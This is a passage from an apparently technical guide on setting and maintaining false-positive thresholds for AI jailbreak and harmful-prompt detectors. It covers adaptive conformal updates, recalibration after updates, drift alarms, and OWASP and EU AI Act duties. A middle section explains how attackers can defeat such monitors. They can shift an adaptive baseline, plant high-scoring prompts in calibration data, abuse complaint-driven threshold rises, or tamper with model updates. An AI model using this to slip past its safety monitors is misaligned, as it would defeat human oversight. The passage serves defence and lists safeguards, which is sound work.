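The long-run false-positive rate follows from adding up the steps. After T legitimate inputs, the threshold has moved by γ times the difference between the actual number of false alarms and αT. It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because above 1 it flags nothing and starts to fall, and below 0 it flags everything and starts to rise. The average false-positive rate therefore differs from α by at most

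(1 + γ) / (γT)

After 10,000 inputs with γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.21 percentage points. It holds however the traffic changes, which is a large advantage over a fixed conformal threshold.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) proved a similar limit for their version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They tested it on predictions of stock-market volatility that were meant to be right 90% of the time. A fixed method strayed far from that target in some cases, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's errors varied no more than chance would explain.

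Their version adjusts the error level and then takes the threshold from the ranked calibration scores, rather than moving the threshold directly. This matters for detectors whose scores are unevenly spread. If most scores lie above 0.99, one step of 0.0495 in the raw threshold could jump over nearly all of them, whereas a change in rank can't skip so many inputs unnoticed.

Either version needs a suitable step size, γ. Gibbs and Candès note that a larger γ makes the method faster to respond but less stable. They used γ = 0.005 with an error target of 10%. With a target of 1%, the same γ would be too large, because three false alarms in quick succession would push the error level below zero. The detector would then flag nothing until almost 100 legitimate inputs had passed.

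Like the conformal guarantee, the rule doesn't cover the detection rate. The value of e comes only from legitimate inputs, so a new jailbreak that passes unnoticed has no effect on the threshold. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes the rule's guarantee as weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A detector that flagged 4% of customers in one week and none in the next three would satisfy it.

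The rule also requires true labels. In the stock-market test, the correct answer arrived every day, but a shop never confirms the correct label for most of its messages. If the shop treats every passed message as correct and learns of false alarms only from the 20% of wrongly blocked customers who complain, the rule settles at a true false-positive rate of about 4.8% instead of 1%. Updating the rule only with randomly audited messages, both flagged and unflagged, avoids this error. The threshold then changes more slowly, because 200 audited legitimate messages a day contain only about two false alarms at the 1% target.

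### Keeping a threshold's meaning after a detector update

A detector update can change every score at once, so small corrections are too slow. According to Cisco, if a customer has chosen to block about one request in 1,000, an update shouldn't change that rate to one in 200 or one in 20,000. The company therefore recalibrates each new detector before release.

Berlin's method gives every release of the detector the same output scale. Engineers run the new detector on a large set of harmless inputs, work out what share of them reaches each raw score, and convert that share to a fixed calibrated score. A calibrated score of 0.5 always means that one harmless input in 1,000 scores at least as high, so customers can keep their thresholds even when the raw scores change.

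Berlin tested the conversion on card payments, with a simple fraud detector.

| Calibrated score | Intended false-positive rate | Raw score | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

A customer can't simply guess a raw-score threshold, because lowering the intended rate from 0.1% to 0.01% means raising the threshold from 0.02 to almost 1. The measured rates are close to the intended ones, although the last is based on only 13 flagged payments and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used one detector and random parts of one data set, so it shows that the conversion works on similar data, but not how well it holds through a series of real updates.

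Berlin's rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples is

n ≈ 4 / (r² · p)

where p is the intended false-positive rate and r is the relative error that the operator will accept. To keep the rate within a quarter of its target, a 1% budget takes 6,400 examples and a 0.1% budget takes 64,000.

Berlin measures detection quality separately by design. The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an update separates attacks from legitimate inputs much better, the best false-positive rate under the cost rule may change, and the operator can offer the new rate as an announced change.

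The same approach works when the detector stays the same but the model it reads changes. Shire and Kim rescored their stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold. In the first phase of their study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. They also tried two methods of translating the new model's internal activity back into the old model's form. These preserved AUROC, but one left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

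An operator doesn't always know when a supplier has updated a model, so Shire and Kim also tested an alarm. It compares the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after the suspected change:

estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − m₁)/s₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − m₀)/s₀)]

T is the threshold, m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, m₁ and s₁ are those of the new scores, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The alarm sounds when the estimate is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The alarm caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. In the other cases, the alarm stayed silent 90% of the time.

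Stored prompts can reveal a change in the model, but because they were collected earlier, they can't show whether customers now send different messages. Cisco therefore says its calibration doesn't replace fresh legitimate data or monitoring for drift.

### Baselines that attackers can move

Fresh data come from live traffic, which attackers can influence. The risk is greatest when a detector automatically updates its baseline for normal behaviour. For example, a detector might represent messages as points, average the last n accepted ones and flag anything farther than a distance r from that average. An attacker can then send harmless but unusual messages just inside the limit. Each one moves the average by about r/n in the attacker's chosen direction, so the next message can be slightly more unusual, until a real attack falls inside the limit.

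Legitimate messages pull the average back. If attackers supply a share f of the accepted messages, the average settles at a distance of about

f · r / (1 − f)

from its proper place. That is 1% of r when attackers send 1% of messages, 25% of r when they send a fifth, and the whole of r when they send half. Learning more slowly, with a larger n, delays the shift but doesn't make it smaller. The formula is also optimistic for the defender, because a displaced baseline starts to reject legitimate messages on its far side, and those no longer pull it back.

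A threshold calculated from ranks can be easier to manipulate than an average, because a few high-scoring attacks hidden in the calibration set are enough to raise it. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones. After they recalculated the threshold from this set, the detector caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. With a 0.1% budget, a single planted prompt could do similar damage.

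Learning only from messages that passed, the obvious defence, makes the detector flag more legitimate traffic with each recalibration. Each round flags the most unusual 1% of the messages that earlier rounds left in. After ten rounds, the detector flags almost 10% of the original legitimate traffic, even without an attacker. A related weakness affects Piet's self-labelling detector, which works when attacks change gradually but can label a wholly new kind of attack as harmless and then learn from that mistake.

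Attackers can also exploit complaints. Under the update rule, the threshold rises by 0.0495 each time a blocked attacker convinces the support team that the message was innocent. Eight such complaints in a short time would raise it from 0.60 to almost 1.

Several safeguards limit these attacks:

- The operator caps how many messages one account can contribute to the baseline, which limits f as long as accounts are hard to create.
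- New data wait before entering the calibration set, and people review the highest-scoring examples, since those determine the threshold.
- The operator keeps a frozen copy of an earlier, checked calibration set and investigates when thresholds from the old and new sets move apart.
- Few people can change the calibration set or the stored attacks. OWASP's *General controls* recommends storing test data separately from training data and models, so that an attacker is less likely to alter both.

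Shire and Kim also considered an attacker who controls the model update itself. For one of three targeted categories of harm, three of five attempts substantially reduced detection without triggering the AUROC check or the alarm on stored harmless prompts. Scoring a set of known harmful prompts separately by category exposed all three. The researchers designed that check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it, so its success rate is probably inflated. Even so, the result is a good reason to examine performance on the fixed attack set by category instead of relying on an average.

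### What OWASP and the EU AI Act ask for

OWASP's guidance is to test a model's behaviour after training or retraining, before every deployment and, where the remaining risk is unacceptable, periodically during use. How often to test during use depends on the risk and on how much relies on the model's output. If performance drops, the organisation can investigate, accept a temporary decline, roll back the model, restrict it to less risky tasks, add oversight or switch it off. OWASP warns that these tests are weak protection against evasion attacks and can miss hidden triggers, so it includes them in a broader monitoring control that also covers logging, detection of suspicious inputs and incident response.

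The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). It also requires automatic logging (Article 12). None of these articles sets a false-positive rate or a retuning interval, but an operator that already logs decisions, audits samples and records the reason for each threshold change will have much of the evidence they require.

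*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A chatbot that answers questions about orders and refunds would normally be in neither group.
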